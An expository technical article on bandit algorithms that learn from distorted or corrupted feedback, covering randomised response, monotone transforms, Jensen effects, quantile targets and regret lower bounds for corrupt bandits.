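# Learning from feedback that passes through a known, partly known or unknown distortion

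## Learning when the reward is seen only through a distortion

Many systems learn by trial and error, choosing an option, receiving a signal about how good it was, and using that signal to choose better next time. Textbooks usually assume that the signal is the reward the learner is trying to increase. In practice the signal is often a distorted version of that reward, because it comes from a rater with a private scale, for example, or a sensor that stops rising above some level. Researchers who study distorted feedback ask what a learner can still find out from it, and how much reward the learner loses in the process.

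Take a service that recommends films. Each user either liked a film or did not, but to protect their privacy users do not send their real answer. Their device flips it with a fixed probability that the service knows, a trick that survey researchers call randomised response. Gajane, Urvoy and Kaufmann (2017), in *Corrupt Bandits for Preserving Local Privacy*, analysed recommenders of this kind. Suppose that 90% of users like film A and 80% like film B, and that A is a sensitive film, so its viewers flip 40% of their answers while B's viewers flip 10%. The share of "liked" reports is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58 for A, and 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for B. A service that takes the reports at face value recommends the worse film, and more data only makes it more certain. (The films are an illustration, but the rates are those of a simulation that Gajane and colleagues ran, with one option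 like A and nine like B.)

The user's real opinion is the *latent reward*: what the learner wants to do well on but does not see. The report that arrives is the *feedback*. The rule that turns latent reward into feedback is the *distortion* or *transform*, $g$. Write $\mu_a$ for the mean latent reward of option $a$ and $\lambda_a$ for its mean feedback, so that $\lambda_a = g(\mu_a)$, or $g_a(\mu_a)$ if each option has its own transform. For yes-or-no signals two numbers describe $g$ completely. They are the false positive rate $\rho_0$, the chance that a true 0 arrives as a 1, and the false negative rate $\rho_1$, the chance that a true 1 arrives as a 0. Then

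$$g(x) = \rho_0 + (1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1)\,x .$$

For film A both rates are 0.4, so $g_A(x) = 0.4 + 0.2x$. Solving $0.58 = 0.4 + 0.2x$ recovers $x = 0.9$. The service can undo the distortion here because it knows what the distortion is.

### Bandits, regret and upper confidence bounds

The standard model of repeated choice like this is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) traces it to Thompson's work on clinical trials and credits Robbins with the modern formulation. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner picks one of $K$ options (arms) and receives a reward drawn from that option's fixed, unknown distribution. The problem is difficult because the learner learns nothing about the options it passed over. If it always plays option 1, it will never discover whether option 2 is better,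 but it may get less reward in the rounds it uses to check.

*Regret* measures the waste. Let $\mu_*$ be the highest mean reward and $\Delta_a = \mu_* - \mu_a$ the *gap* of option $a$. If the learner plays option $a$ a total of $N_a$ times, its regret is

$$R(T) = \sum_{a} \Delta_a N_a ,$$

the latent reward it gave up by not playing the best option throughout. Constant regret per round means that the learner never learned. A good method has regret that grows much more slowly than $T$.

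The obvious plan is to try every option equally often for a while and then stick with whichever did best. As *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) shows, that plan guarantees regret of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithms. The learner can do better by letting the results so far steer its exploration, and the usual device is a *confidence bound*. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and option $a$ has an average reward $\hat\mu_a$ over $n_a$ plays. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expectation, puts the true mean within

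$$r_a = \sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n_a}}$$

of $\hat\mu_a$, except with a probability of order $1/T^4$. The *upper confidence bound* is $\hat\mu_a + r_a$, roughly the best that option $a$ could still turn out to be. The learner plays the option whose upper bound is highest. An option gets a high bound either because it has done well or because the learner has hardly tried it, so a single rule covers both exploring and exploiting.

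The reason it works takes a few lines, and later sections reuse them. Suppose all the intervals do contain the true means, and the learner nonetheless picks an inferior option $a$. Then the upper bound of $a$ is at least that of the best option, which is at least $\mu_*$. But the upper bound of $a$ can't exceed $\mu_a + 2r_a$. So $\Delta_a \le 2r_a$, and rearranging gives

$$n_a \le \frac{8\log T}{\Delta_a^2} .$$

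Each of those plays adds $\Delta_a$ to regret, so option $a$ contributes at most about $8\log T/\Delta_a$. With two films, a gap of 0.1 and 100,000 rounds, the learner shows the worse film at most about 9,200 times and loses about 920 satisfied viewers, compared with 10,000 if it always showed the worse film.

Lai and Robbins proved a matching lower bound for any method that does well on every instance, so logarithmic growth is the best possible. The bound grows without limit as the gaps shrink towards zero, but choosing the worse of two nearly equal options loses little reward, and the regret over all instances stays within order $\sqrt{KT}$, up to logarithmic factors. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that no method can improve on this worst case by more than logarithmic factors.

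If the same rule receives distorted reports, their average converges to $\lambda_a$, and every step of the argument holds with $\lambda$ in place of $\mu$. The learner is therefore guaranteed to quickly find the option with the highest mean feedback. In the opening example this is film B, so the latent regret grows by 0.1 in nearly every round for as long as the service runs, and the learner can't detect this from its statistics. From here on, "regret" means latent regret unless stated otherwise.

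### Best option, order, differences, values

How much a distortion hurts depends on what the learner wants to recover. From least to most demanding, the goal may be to find the best option, the full order of the options, the differences $\mu_a - \mu_b$, or the values $\mu_a$ themselves. Recovering any one of these also gives the ones before it.

Without randomness, each option $a$ always pays exactly $\mu_a$, and the learner sees $g(\mu_a)$, with the same $g$ for all options. If $g$ is strictly increasing (a higher input always gives a higher output), the readings rank the options correctly, so the learner can identify the best one. If $g$ is only *monotone*, meaning that it never reverses an order but may have flat stretches, options with different payoffs can give the same reading. For example, a sensor that tops out at 0.8 gives the same reading for 0.85 and 0.95. The learner then knows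 only that the best option is among those with the highest reading, and further readings can't distinguish between them.

An increasing transform preserves the order of rewards, but it can change which of two differences is larger. If three options are worth 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 and $g$ squares them, the learner sees 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64. The lower step is actually larger than the upper one (0.4 against 0.3), but in the feedback it is smaller (0.24 against 0.39). Regret is a sum of differences, so a learner that knows only the order can play the best option but can't tell how much reward it lost through earlier mistakes. This also explains the restriction to rewards that are not random, because the mean of a random reward depends on how far apart its possible values are, and $g$ doesn't preserve those distances.

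Knowing only the order of the rewards still helps a learner a lot. *Latent Order Bandits* (Carlsson, Mwai and Johansson, 2026) considers users who agree on which films are better but differ on which deserve five stars. The learner knows in advance the possible orders of preference, one for each type of user, but none of the scores. It discards any type whose order contradicts the confidence intervals so far, then plays only options that could be ranked first by some remaining type. With $k$ options and $m$ types, its worst-case regret is of order $\sqrt{\min(k,m)\,T\log T}$, so a small number of types compensates for not knowing the scale.

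In other settings, the feedback determines the differences between the options' mean rewards but not the means themselves. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) studies an observer who tries to infer rewards by watching somebody else learn, and it describes the true means as recoverable only up to an added constant. The constant does not affect which option is best, but it matters when the learner has to compare an option with something outside the set, for instance to decide whether the best film is worth recommending at all.

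### What the learner knows about the distortion

At one extreme, the learner knows $g$ exactly. Privacy mechanisms are the clearest example, since their designers can publish the flip rate. If $g$ is also strictly monotonic, the learner can recover even the values themselves.

The learner may instead know the form of $g$ but not its parameters. For example, it may know that users flip their answers at a constant rate without knowing the rate. It then has only one or two numbers to find, but the feedback alone may not be enough to determine them. Or the learner may have some trusted data, such as answers from a few hundred users who agreed to respond both openly and through the privacy mechanism. It can estimate $g$ from these pairs of answers, but the error in that estimate affects everything it computes afterwards.

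The learner may know even less, only that $g$ is increasing. It can then learn at most the order of the options' rewards, at least when it has only the feedback and those rewards are fixed. If it knows nothing about $g$, then $g$ could just as well be decreasing. Reports of 0.58 and 0.74 are then consistent with either film being the better one, and no method can pick the better film more reliably than guessing.

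Assuming that the distortion is monotone helps when all the options share it, but not when each option has its own transform. Both transforms in the opening example are strictly increasing, and the order still reversed because A and B went through different ones. Gajane and colleagues allow the $g_a$ to differ completely from one option to the next, and they draw a case in which two options have the same mean feedback but different mean rewards. Their learner can handle this because it knows every $g_a$. If it knew only that each one was increasing, the feedback couldn't rule out any ranking, because for any true means and any mean feedback strictly between 0 and 1, each option has an increasing curve through its pair $(\mu_a, \lambda_a)$. Where a transform belongs to a rater who scores many options, the learner can at least compare options within that rater's scores.

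### Adversaries with a budget, and arbitrary contamination

Two other lines of work also speak of "corrupted" bandits, and their results are easy to misapply here.

In one of them an adversary tampers with the rewards. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, give the example of click fraud, where a competitor's bots repeatedly search for terms that bring up an ad and never click on it, so that the ad looks worthless. The adversary sees the drawn rewards and everything the learner has done so far. It may change any rewards, as long as the largest change to any option in each round, summed over all rounds, is at most $C$. Regret grows linearly in $C$, on top of the usual logarithmic term, and Lykouris and colleagues prove that no method with logarithmic regret on clean data can avoid this. They measure regret in altered rewards rather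 than latent ones, but switching between the two changes it by at most $2C$. Regret also grows linearly in $C$ when $d$ numeric features describe each option. For this setting, Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, reach a rate of $\sqrt{dT\log K} + dC$, up to logarithms, when $C$ is known.

In the other line of work, accidents corrupt some of the observations. Each observation comes from the true distribution $P$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and from an unrestricted distribution $H$ otherwise. The motivating example in *Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (Basu, Maillard and Mathieu, 2022) is a beekeeper who compares treatments against mites by counting dead mites by hand, and sometimes miscounts badly. Regret is calculated from the true rewards. If the gap in mean reward between the best option and another is too small,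 no amount of data can reliably tell them apart. For normally distributed rewards with variance 1, *CRIMED* (Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) shows that logarithmic regret requires every gap to exceed $2\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\right)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this is about 0.28 standard deviations. The learner also has to know $\varepsilon$, or a bound on it, and $\varepsilon$ must be below one half.

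Inversion doesn't work against either, because there is no fixed function to invert. The adversary's changes depend on the round and the history, and $H$ can be anything. The guarantees for these settings also don't carry over to a fixed distortion, which acts in every round, so its "budget" $C$ grows with $T$. Film A's viewers flip 40% of their answers, so $C$ is about 40,000 over 100,000 rounds, and a bound that multiplies $C$ by $K/\Delta_a$ is far above the worst possible regret.

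The contamination model also describes the feedback on film A. The mean feedback is $0.4 + 0.2\mu = 0.2\,\mu + 0.8 \times \tfrac12$, so a report is the user's real opinion with probability 0.2 and a fair coin toss with probability 0.8. This is contamination at $\varepsilon = 0.8$, well above one half. If the replacement values were arbitrary, a mean report of 0.58 would be consistent with any true share of satisfied viewers from 0 to 1. Because the service knows that the coin is fair, the only consistent share is 0.9.

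## Distorting single observations and distorting averages

The equation $\lambda_a = g_a(\mu_a)$ relates two averages. It holds for users who flip their answers at a fixed rate because $g_a$ is then a straight line, so transforming the rewards and then averaging them gives the same result as transforming their average. When the distortion is curved, as when a rater compresses the top of the scale while scoring each film, the average of the distorted scores generally differs from the distorted value of the average score.

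Let $X$ denote the latent reward in a single round and $Y$ the feedback. Three models of the distortion are common, and each requires a different kind of inversion.

In the first setting, the learner observes $Y = g(X)$ instead of the reward $X$. This is a *sample-level* distortion because $g$ acts on each reward separately, and there is no other noise. If $g$ is strictly increasing and the learner knows it, the learner can apply $g^{-1}$ to each observation to recover the exact reward, then average the rewards.

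In the second case, $Y = g(X) + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero that doesn't depend on $X$. An example is a sensor with a curved response and electrical noise at its output. Applying $g^{-1}$ to a reading no longer gives back $X$, because the inverse also distorts the noise.

In the third, $\lambda = g(\mu)$. This *mean-level* distortion relates the average reward to the average feedback but does not specify how a single reward becomes a single reading. Gajane and colleagues use this model, and their learner averages the feedback before inverting $g$.

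Which recipe is right depends on where the randomness enters. If each option's reward is fixed and only $\varepsilon$ varies, the second model reduces to the third, so the learner should average and then invert. If the reward varies and $\varepsilon$ is zero, the second model reduces to the first, so the learner should invert and then average. If both vary, neither recipe works. When rewards are always 0 or 1, the mean feedback is $g(0) + (g(1)-g(0))\mu$, which is a straight line in $\mu$ whatever the shape of $g$ between 0 and 1. This is why Gajane and colleagues can treat describing the distortion by single outcomes and by means as equivalent for binary rewards.

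### How a shared increasing distortion reverses averages

Suppose that option A always pays 0.5, while option B pays 1 with probability 0.55 and otherwise 0, so B is better on average. The learner sees only the square root of each reward. This distortion is strictly increasing and the same for both options, but it raises every reading from A to $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.707$ and leaves B's readings at 1 and 0, with an average of 0.55. A learner that chooses by these averages settles on A and loses 0.05 per round on average, or about 5,000 over 100,000 rounds.

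The reason is *Jensen's inequality*. If $g$ is concave (it rises ever more slowly), then

$$E[g(X)] \le g(E[X]),$$

with equality only if $X$ is constant or $g$ is straight over the range of $X$. A concave distortion therefore marks down options whose rewards vary, and a convex one favours them. An approximation shows by how much. Expanding $g$ around the mean gives

$$\lambda_a \approx g(\mu_a) + \tfrac12\, g''(\mu_a)\, v_a ,$$

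where $v_a$ is the variance of the option's reward. For two options with similar means, the feedback reverses the order roughly when the better option is the one marked down and

$$\tfrac12 \left|\frac{g''}{g'}\right| \times (\text{difference in variance}) > (\text{gap in mean reward}).$$

For the square root near 0.5, $|g''/g'|$ is 1. B has variance 0.2475 and A has variance 0, so the markdown is about 0.12, more than twice the gap of 0.05.

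Either of two conditions guarantees that $g$ preserves the order of the options' average rewards. The first is that $g$ is affine, $g(x) = \alpha + \beta x$ with $\beta > 0$. The second is that $g$ is increasing and one option *first-order stochastically dominates* the other. Option A dominates option B in this sense if, for every threshold $x$, A is at least as likely as B to give a reward above $x$. If we sort each option's rewards from lowest to highest and pair them by rank, A's reward is at least as high as B's in every pair. An increasing $g$ preserves this, so A's average feedback is also at least as high.

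If $g$ can be any increasing function, no condition weaker than dominance guarantees that the ranking of means survives. Suppose B exceeds some threshold more often than A, and $g$ is almost flat except for a steep rise at that threshold. The mean feedback is then close to the chance of exceeding the threshold, so B has the higher mean feedback even if its mean reward is lower. Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes*, give dominance as the necessary and sufficient condition for a ranking of means to survive every increasing transform. In the example, neither A nor B dominates, because A is more likely to give a reward above 0.4 and B is more likely to give one above 0.6.

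This problem has caused a dispute in economics. Surveys ask people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy", and researchers use the answers to compare the average happiness of groups. Bond and Lang (2016), in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, argue that the answers almost never support such a comparison. The usual analysis assumes that happiness follows a normal distribution in each group and estimates the mean and standard deviation from the shares in the three categories. But two normal distributions with means $m_1, m_2$ and unequal standard deviations $s_1, s_2$ always cross, at

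$$u^* = \frac{m_2 s_1 - m_1 s_2}{s_1 - s_2},$$

so neither dominates the other. In one of their examples, 20% of the first group are very happy, 60% pretty happy and 20% not too happy, and in the second group the shares are 28%, 53% and 19%. The second group looks happier at both ends of the scale. With the category boundaries at 0 and 1, its estimated mean is 0.60 against 0.50, but its standard deviation is also larger, 0.68 against 0.59. Replacing happiness $H$ by $-e^{-cH}$ keeps every person in the same order, and for any $c$ above about 1.75 it gives the first group the higher average. (For this transform $|g''/g'| = c$, and the rough rule above happens to be exact.)

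Chen and colleagues report that Bond and Lang examined nine well-known findings of happiness research, rejected equal variances in eight, and reversed all nine with exponential transforms. *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research* replies that a reversal requires people to use the scale in a strongly non-linear way, and that the economic and psychological evidence points to nearly linear use. Both sides can be right, because without dominance some increasing $g$ reverses the order, but that $g$ may be more curved than anyone has reason to expect. A learner that can bound $|g''/g'|$ can use the rule above to judge roughly which gaps are large enough to trust.

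### Whether to average or invert first

A learner that knows $g$ exactly can still get the wrong answer by doing the two steps in the wrong order. Take binary feedback whose mean is $\mu^2$, a mean-level distortion, and an option with $\mu = 0.5$. A quarter of the readings are 1. The inverse of squaring is the square root, which leaves 0 and 1 as they are, so inverting each reading and then averaging gives 0.25. Averaging first gives 0.25 as well, but the learner then takes the square root and arrives at 0.5, which is correct. (Gajane and colleagues use inversion of each reading as a baseline in their experiments.)

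With a sample-level distortion, the opposite mistake is to average the readings before undoing the distortion. In the square-root example, squaring each reading and then averaging gives the correct values, 0.5 for A and 0.55 for B. Averaging first and then squaring gives 0.5 for A and $0.55^2 \approx 0.30$ for B, so the learner again prefers A, and by a wider margin than if it had left the readings alone.

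Averaging first, where it is the right thing to do, has an error that a short calculation gives. Let $\hat\lambda$ be the average of $n$ independent readings with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $h = g^{-1}$. Differentiating $h(g(x)) = x$ once and then again gives

$$h'(\lambda) = \frac{1}{g'(\mu)}, \qquad h''(\lambda) = -\frac{g''(\mu)}{g'(\mu)^3}.$$

The estimate of the mean reward is $h(\hat\lambda)$, and expanding it around $\lambda$ gives

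$$h(\hat\lambda) \approx \mu + \frac{\hat\lambda - \lambda}{g'(\mu)} - \frac{g''(\mu)}{2\,g'(\mu)^3}\,(\hat\lambda - \lambda)^2 .$$

The deviation $\hat\lambda - \lambda$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/n$, so

$$\text{variance} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n\,g'(\mu)^2}, \qquad \text{bias} \approx -\frac{g''(\mu)\,\sigma^2}{2n\,g'(\mu)^3}.$$

For $g(x) = x^2$ and $\mu = 0.5$, we have $g' = 1$, $g'' = 2$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.1875$. After 100 readings, the standard error is about 0.043 and the estimate is on average about 0.002 too low. The bias shrinks like $1/n$ and the standard error only like $1/\sqrt n$, so the bias hardly matters with a reasonable amount of data. Inverting each reading separately is the case $n = 1$, where the bias is largest (exactly $-0.25$ here), and averaging many such estimates does not reduce it.

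### Flat stretches and ceilings

The variance has the squared slope $g'(\mu)^2$ in its denominator, so with the same noise in the feedback, halving the slope quadruples the number of readings needed for the same accuracy. For film A, the slope is 0.2 and the feedback variance is $0.58 \times 0.42 \approx 0.244$. To estimate the share of satisfied viewers with a standard error of 0.05, the service needs about 2,400 flipped answers, compared with 36 honest ones. The regret bound that Gajane and colleagues prove for randomised response also has the squared slope in its denominator.

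The error in the estimate depends on the ratio of noise to slope, $\sigma/g'$, so a small slope does no harm if the noise is correspondingly small in the same place. For example, binary feedback with mean $\mu^2$ has slope $2\mu$, which is close to zero for poor options. But its variance is $\mu^2(1-\mu^2)$, so the variance of the estimate after $n$ readings is about $(1-\mu^2)/(4n)$, which stays below $1/(4n)$ as $\mu$ falls. This approximation needs enough readings to include a fair number of 1s.

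The formula fails at a point where the slope is zero, which can occur even if $g$ is strictly increasing. For example, $g(x) = 0.5 + 4(x-0.5)^3$ rises from 0 to 1 and has zero slope only at 0.5. For an option with $\mu = 0.5$, an error of order $n^{-1/2}$ in the average feedback becomes an error of order $n^{-1/6}$ in the estimated reward. Halving that error takes 64 times as much data instead of four times.

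Where $g$ is flat over a whole interval, as with the sensor that clips rewards at 0.8, more data doesn't help. Suppose option C always pays 0.7, and option D pays 1 or 0.45 with equal probability, a mean of 0.725. D's readings average $(0.8+0.45)/2 = 0.625$, so C looks better under the clipped feedback. Even a learner that knows about the ceiling may be unable to correct for it. Half of D's readings are 0.8, and if rewards can't exceed 1, each of these comes from a reward between 0.8 and 1. D's mean is therefore between 0.625 and 0.725, a range that includes C's 0.7.

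Assumptions about the rewards can sometimes make up for the loss. Suppose the learner knows that rewards are normally distributed around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.1. An option with mean 0.85 then gives 31% of its readings below the ceiling and one with mean 0.95 gives 7%, so the learner can tell them apart. Happiness researchers make the same kind of assumption when they estimate a mean from three categories. But the data can't confirm the assumed shape above the ceiling, where the learner needs it.

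A flat stretch in $g_a$ is harmless if the learner can still tell from the feedback that an inferior option is worse than the best one. Gajane and colleagues require $g_a$ to be strictly monotonic for their algorithms, but they conjecture that one of the algorithms needs only $\lambda_a \neq g_a(\mu_*)$ for every inferior option $a$. This condition means that the option's actual mean feedback differs from what it would be if the option were as good as the best.

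### When noise comes after the distortion

The rewards can also vary in the second model, $Y = g(X) + \varepsilon$, where $W = g(X)$ is the reading without noise. In the square-root example the inverse is squaring, and the average of $(W+\varepsilon)^2$ is the average of $W^2$ plus the noise variance. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, squaring each reading and then averaging gives 0.51 for A and 0.56 for B. Both estimates are too high, but their order is right because the noise variance is the same for both options. If the noise in A's readings had a standard deviation of 0.3, A's estimate would be 0.59, and A would wrongly rank above B. Averaging the readings before squaring would not recover B's average reward, because B's rewards vary before the distortion acts.

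The learner needs the average of $g^{-1}(W)$, and for a general $g$ this requires the whole distribution of $W$. Adding independent noise smears that distribution out, an operation called convolution, and statisticians call the reverse *deconvolution*. It relies on the characteristic function $\varphi$, the Fourier transform of a distribution, because convolution turns into multiplication:

$$\varphi_Y(t) = \varphi_W(t)\,\varphi_\varepsilon(t).$$

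The learner estimates $\varphi_Y$ from the readings, divides by $\varphi_\varepsilon$, and transforms back. Because $\varphi_\varepsilon(t)$ is usually close to zero for large $t$, the division magnifies small sampling errors. Most estimators therefore damp the high frequencies, which blurs the estimate somewhat.

Hall and Lahiri (2008), in *Estimation of distributions, moments and quantiles in deconvolution problems*, work out how difficult this is. The readings alone don't determine the distribution of $W$ if the distribution of the noise is unknown. The learner has to know the noise distribution, or have separate measurements of the noise, or have repeated readings of the same reward. The averages of whole-number powers of $W$ are then easy to estimate. The average of $W^2$ is the average of $Y^2$ minus the noise variance, so one subtraction corrects the square-root example, and the error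 of this estimate falls like $1/\sqrt n$. Fractional powers are harder. If the distortion had been squaring, the learner would need the average of $\sqrt W$, and Hall and Lahiri show that the $1/\sqrt n$ rate is then possible only if the noise distribution is rough enough. Normal noise is too smooth, so it can make squaring very slow to undo even though the square-root distortion is easy to undo under the same noise.

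### Aiming at a quantile

Quantiles avoid much of this trouble. The $\tau$-quantile of an option is the smallest value $x$ such that a share of at least $\tau$ of its rewards are at or below $x$. The median is the 0.5-quantile. If $g$ is strictly increasing, a reward is at or below $x$ exactly when its reading is at or below $g(x)$. The $\tau$-quantile of the feedback is therefore $g$ of the $\tau$-quantile of the reward, so the learner can rank the options correctly by any quantile without knowing $g$. In the square-root example, the median rewards are 0.5 for A and 1 for B, and the median readings are 0.707 and 1. Clipping is not strictly increasing, but it still leaves every quantile below the ceiling unchanged.

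This works only for the first of the three models. When noise enters after the distortion, the median reading generally no longer equals $g$ of the median reward. For example, if normal noise with standard deviation 0.3 enters after the square root, B's median reading falls from 1 to about 0.63, below A's. Recovering the quantile then requires deconvolution again, and Hall and Lahiri find that the mean squared error generally falls more slowly than $1/n$. *Adaptive quantile estimation in deconvolution with unknown error distribution* (2013) extends the theory to noise whose distribution is not known beforehand.

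A quantile target can favor an option with a lower mean. An option that pays 0.6 with probability 0.51 and otherwise nothing has a median of 0.6 and a mean of 0.306. A learner that ranks by medians prefers it to A and loses 0.194 per round on average. The choice of $\tau$ can also change the ranking, since B beats A for every $\tau$ above 0.45 and loses to A below that.

If rewards are symmetric around their mean on the latent scale, the mean and median are equal, so ranking the median readings also ranks the mean rewards. Chen and colleagues use this to defend much of the happiness research that Bond and Lang criticized. The normal and logistic distributions in the standard models are symmetric, so the published estimates hold when read as statements about medians. Chen and colleagues treat whether a policy maker should care about the median as a separate question. One answer they discuss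 is that a government might aim to bring people up to a sufficient level of welfare, for which a quantile is a natural measure.

Szörényi, Busa-Fekete and colleagues (2015), in *Qualitative Multi-Armed Bandits*, built bandit algorithms on this idea. Their motivating example is a trial of pain medication in which patients report "no pain", "mild", "moderate" or "severe", which can be ordered but not averaged. They use a bound on the entire distribution function instead of Hoeffding's inequality. After $m$ plays, the observed share of outcomes at or below $x$ is within $c_m$ of the true share, for all $x$ at once, where $c_m$ shrinks like $\sqrt{(\log m)/m}$. The true $\tau$-quantile then lies between the observed quantiles at $\tau - c_m$ and $\tau + c_m$.

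Their first algorithm plays every remaining option once per round and discards an option when the upper limit for its quantile, with a small tolerance added to $\tau$, falls below the highest lower limit. The number of plays an option needs grows with the inverse square of its gap, up to logarithmic factors, as it does for means. But the gap here is a difference in probability, so an increasing transform of the rewards can't change it, and the number of reward levels doesn't matter.

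Regret needs a new definition when outcomes are labels such as "mild" and "severe", which can't be subtracted. Szörényi and colleagues call an outcome good if, roughly, it is at least as good as the highest $\tau$-quantile of any option. Regret is then how many fewer good outcomes the learner gets than the best option would provide. Their second algorithm has logarithmic regret for any fixed set of options, but they also show that no algorithm can guarantee regret growing more slowly than $T$ over all possible sets. Options A and B show why when $\tau = 0.45$. If B gives 0 slightly less than 45% of the time, its quantile is 1, so only a reward of 1 is good and A never gives one. If B gives 0 slightly more than 45% of the time, the highest quantile is A's 0.5, so A always gives a good outcome and B fails to almost half the time. The learner needs a very long time to tell these cases apart,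 and until then it loses about half a good outcome per round in one of them, whereas confusing two options with nearly equal means loses little reward per round.

Later work studies variants of this task. Nikolakakis, Kalogerias and colleagues (2021), in *Quantile Multi-Armed Bandits*, find the option with the highest quantile in a number of plays that is optimal up to logarithmic factors. *Quantile Bandits for Best Arms Identification* (2020) is about finding the best $m$ options within a fixed number of rounds. The algorithm in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to A/B-testing and best-arm identification* (2019) concentrates its plays on the current best option and its closest competitors until their confidence limits separate. Gilbert, Weng and Xu (2016), in *Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes*, optimize quantiles in problems where each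 action also affects later situations.

Like a quantile, the probability that an outcome of one option beats an outcome of another depends only on the order of outcomes. *Dueling Bandits with Qualitative Feedback* (Xu, Honda and Sugiyama, 2018) ranks options by this probability and estimates it from the separate outcomes, without direct comparisons. B beats A with probability 0.55 under every strictly increasing $g$. That probability would be the same if B won by small margins and lost by large ones, so this target too can favour an option with a lower mean.

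## Bandits with a known distortion for each option

A service that sets its own flip rates knows exactly how the reports on each film relate to its viewers' opinions. Gajane and colleagues call the learner's problem a *corrupt bandit* when the learner knows every function $g_a$ in $\lambda_a = g_a(\mu_a)$. Each function must be continuous and strictly monotone, but some may be increasing and others decreasing. Most of the results are for yes-or-no rewards and feedback, so $\mu_a$ and $\lambda_a$ are probabilities.

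Privacy and unreliable networks can both cause such problems. An advertising system often gets a message only when a user clicks, and the network loses some of these messages, so silence can mean that the user wasn't interested or that the message was lost. If a share $\rho_1$ of the clicks goes missing and nothing produces false clicks, then $g(x) = (1-\rho_1)x$. An engineer who has measured the loss rate for each type of ad knows each $g_a$.

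### How much regret is unavoidable

Number the options so that option 1 has the highest mean reward. Before the learner can leave an inferior option $a$ alone, it has to rule out that $a$ is as good as option 1. If $a$ were that good, its feedback would average $g_a(\mu_1)$ instead of $\lambda_a$. So the learner has to tell apart two coins, one with bias $\lambda_a$ and one with bias $g_a(\mu_1)$. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how easy that is:

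$$d(x,y) = x\log\frac{x}{y} + (1-x)\log\frac{1-x}{1-y}.$$

It is the average evidence per toss for bias $x$ over bias $y$ when $x$ is the truth. It is zero only if $x = y$, and for nearby values it is about $(x-y)^2/(2y(1-y))$. Gajane and colleagues prove that

$$\liminf_{T\to\infty} \frac{R(T)}{\log T} \;\ge\; \sum_{a \ne 1} \frac{\Delta_a}{d(\lambda_a,\, g_a(\mu_1))}$$

for every *uniformly efficient* learner, meaning one whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of $T$ on every problem with these $g_a$. Some condition of this kind is necessary, because a learner that always plays option 1 has no regret at all when option 1 happens to be the best.

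The proof compares the real problem with an imaginary one. In the imaginary problem, the mean reward of one inferior option $a$ is $\mu_1 + \eta$, for some small $\eta > 0$, and nothing else changes. Option $a$ is then the best. The only feedback that differs between the two problems is the feedback from $a$, which averages $\lambda_a$ in the real problem and $g_a(\mu_1+\eta)$ in the imaginary one. Each play of $a$ therefore yields $d(\lambda_a, g_a(\mu_1+\eta))$ of evidence on average, and the expected total after $T$ rounds is

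$$E[N_a]\; d(\lambda_a,\, g_a(\mu_1+\eta)).$$

(The learner decides as it goes along how often to play $a$, but a result known as Wald's lemma justifies the multiplication anyway.)

An efficient learner has to behave very differently in the two problems. In the real one it plays option 1 almost always, so the expected share $p$ of rounds it spends on option 1 tends to 1. In the imaginary one each play of option 1 costs at least $\eta$, so for any $\alpha > 0$ and large enough $T$ the learner plays it fewer than $T^{\alpha}$ times on average, a share $q$ below $T^{\alpha-1}$. Yet the learner's choices depend only on the feedback (and perhaps on its own random numbers), and no processing of data can create evidence that the data didn't contain. The total evidence is therefore at least $d(p,q)$. Since $d(p,q) \ge p\log(1/q) - \log 2$, this is at least about $(1-\alpha)\log T$. As $\alpha$ can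 be as small as we like, for large $T$

$$E[N_a] \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\log T}{d(\lambda_a,\, g_a(\mu_1+\eta))}.$$

As $\eta$ goes to zero, the denominator tends to $d(\lambda_a, g_a(\mu_1))$ because $g_a$ is continuous. Multiplying by $\Delta_a$ and summing over the inferior options gives the bound.

Because $g_a$ is strictly monotonic, $g_a(\mu_1)$ cannot equal $\lambda_a$. If $g_a$ rose and then fell, the two could be equal, in which case the divergence would be zero and no efficient learner could exist. $g_1$ does not appear in the bound because an efficient learner plays the best option in nearly every round, and so in the long run gets plenty of readings from that option, however weak the signal in each one.

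### Confidence limits on the feedback scale

Gajane and colleagues adapt existing bandit algorithms by keeping all the statistics on the feedback scale and converting to rewards only at the end. Their *kl-UCB-CF* (the last two letters stand for "corrupted feedback") computes the average feedback $\hat\lambda_a$ over the $N_a$ plays of option $a$, and then the interval of all values $y$ with

$$N_a\, d(\hat\lambda_a, y) \le f(t), \qquad f(t) = \log t + 3\log\log t .$$

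This interval runs from $\ell_a$ to $u_a$. The learner scores each option by the highest mean reward compatible with the interval. This is $g_a^{-1}(u_a)$ if $g_a$ is increasing, and $g_a^{-1}(\ell_a)$ if it is decreasing, since lower mean feedback then corresponds to a higher mean reward. The learner plays the option with the highest score.

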